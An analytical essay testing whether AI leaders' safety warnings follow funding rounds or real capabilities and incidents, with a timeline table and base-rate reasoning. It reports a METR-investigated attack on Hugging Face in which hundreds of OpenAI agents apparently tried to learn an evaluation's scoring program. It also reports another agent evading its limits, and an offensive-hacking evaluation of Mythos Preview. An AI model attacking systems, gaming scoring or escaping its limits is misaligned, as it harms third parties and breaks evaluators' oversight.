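The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview was better founded. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Altman's remark about fear-based marketing concerned this decision. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, then tested the model itself. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute cautioned that nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

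Anthropic had therefore not made up the model's ability to find weaknesses. Altman could still be right that the announcement was good marketing, because such a model is valuable to anyone who wants to repair those weaknesses, and Anthropic was giving selected companies access to it. The test is evidence against the idea that the company was bluffing, but we can infer little from it about what Anthropic would have done if the danger had been bad for business.

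The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an event, not a prediction. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated it and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI had not wanted the attack and suffered for it, so nobody can plausibly call it a publicity stunt.

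METR's findings support the warning that AI systems might pursue a goal by harmful means nobody asked for. The findings can't confirm Amodei's forecast of a swarm that takes over the internet, because that forecast concerns stronger models.

### Setting the warnings beside the money and the incidents

Marketing should bring warnings when companies need money, and real fear should bring them after new capabilities and accidents.

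| Date | Warning | Money | New model or incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 in February | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI in July | GPT-2 |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | | GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Altman's Senate testimony; extinction statement | Anthropic raises $450 million | |
| September and October 2024 | None; Altman and Amodei publish hopeful essays | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
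| January and February 2026 | Amodei's January essay | Anthropic raises $30 billion in February | |
| April 2026 | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | | Mythos Preview |
| May and June 2026 | Papers on recursive self-improvement | Funding round values Anthropic at $965 billion; Anthropic and OpenAI file to sell shares | New flagship models from both |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | | Hugging Face attack |
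| September 2026 | Amodei calls for a slowdown and Altman agrees | Altman puts off OpenAI's share sale | Another OpenAI agent evades its limits, after Amodei's essay |
| October and November 2026 | Amodei's message on listing day; his second essay | Anthropic publishes its prospectus and sells its shares | |

Most of the warnings in the table came close to a funding round or share sale, as the critics would expect, but AI companies raised money so often in 2026 that this would have been hard to avoid. On five dates that year, Anthropic raised money, filed to sell shares, published its prospectus or listed. About 57% of the year falls within 30 days of one of those dates, so if the table's seven warnings from 2026 had been given on random days, about four would be expected to fall that close. Four or five did, depending on which day in May Anthropic closed its funding round.

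Even a marketer who gave every warning inside those periods would be only about 1.75 times (1/0.57) as likely to give any particular warning then as someone who ignored money. With a likelihood ratio that low, a single suspicious date is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

The same objection applies to the last column. Companies released new models in most months of 2026, so a warning on almost any date would come soon after a release. Anyone who compiles such a table also has to decide which speeches and accidents count as major, and a different choice could change the pattern.

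The autumn of 2024 is more informative because the two explanations predict different things. Altman published his cheerful essay while OpenAI was raising $6.6 billion, then one of the largest private investments ever. If he thought alarm impressed investors, he would probably have kept sounding it while he was raising money. In September 2026 he did the reverse, agreeing that the industry had to slow down while postponing his own share sale. His alarm has not followed his need for investors' money in any simple way.

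Amodei's record is harder to interpret. His January essay came shortly before a funding round, and he kept issuing warnings through the weeks of Anthropic's listing. On the day the shares began trading, he spoke of misuse, economic disruption and loss of control, and promised to pace the company's work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If he believes the warnings, he would want new shareholders to know about possible delays in advance, but he might also have said this as marketing, since the listing drew worldwide attention.

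His move from June's conditional offer to September's call for a slowdown is better evidence than the dates. The share sale can't easily explain the change, because Anthropic had already filed for the sale in June. The two reasons he gave, the Hugging Face attack and the summer's faster progress, came between the offer and the call. But the government's order cutting foreign nationals off from Anthropic's models also came in June, so a wish to win back control from Washington could have played a part.

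The next year will offer a cleaner test of whether the warnings follow money or events. Anthropic's employees and early investors cannot yet sell most of their shares. Moadel describes restrictions lasting 180 days, which would end around 18 May 2027 if they run from the listing, and The National reports that some shares will become available earlier, in stages around the company's first earnings reports. People inside Anthropic have a strong interest in the share price on those days. Contracts and the accounting calendar set the dates, whereas accidents and new capabilities can come at any time. If Amodei's warnings become noticeably louder or quieter just before those dates, regardless of developments in his models, the timing will be much harder to attribute to chance.
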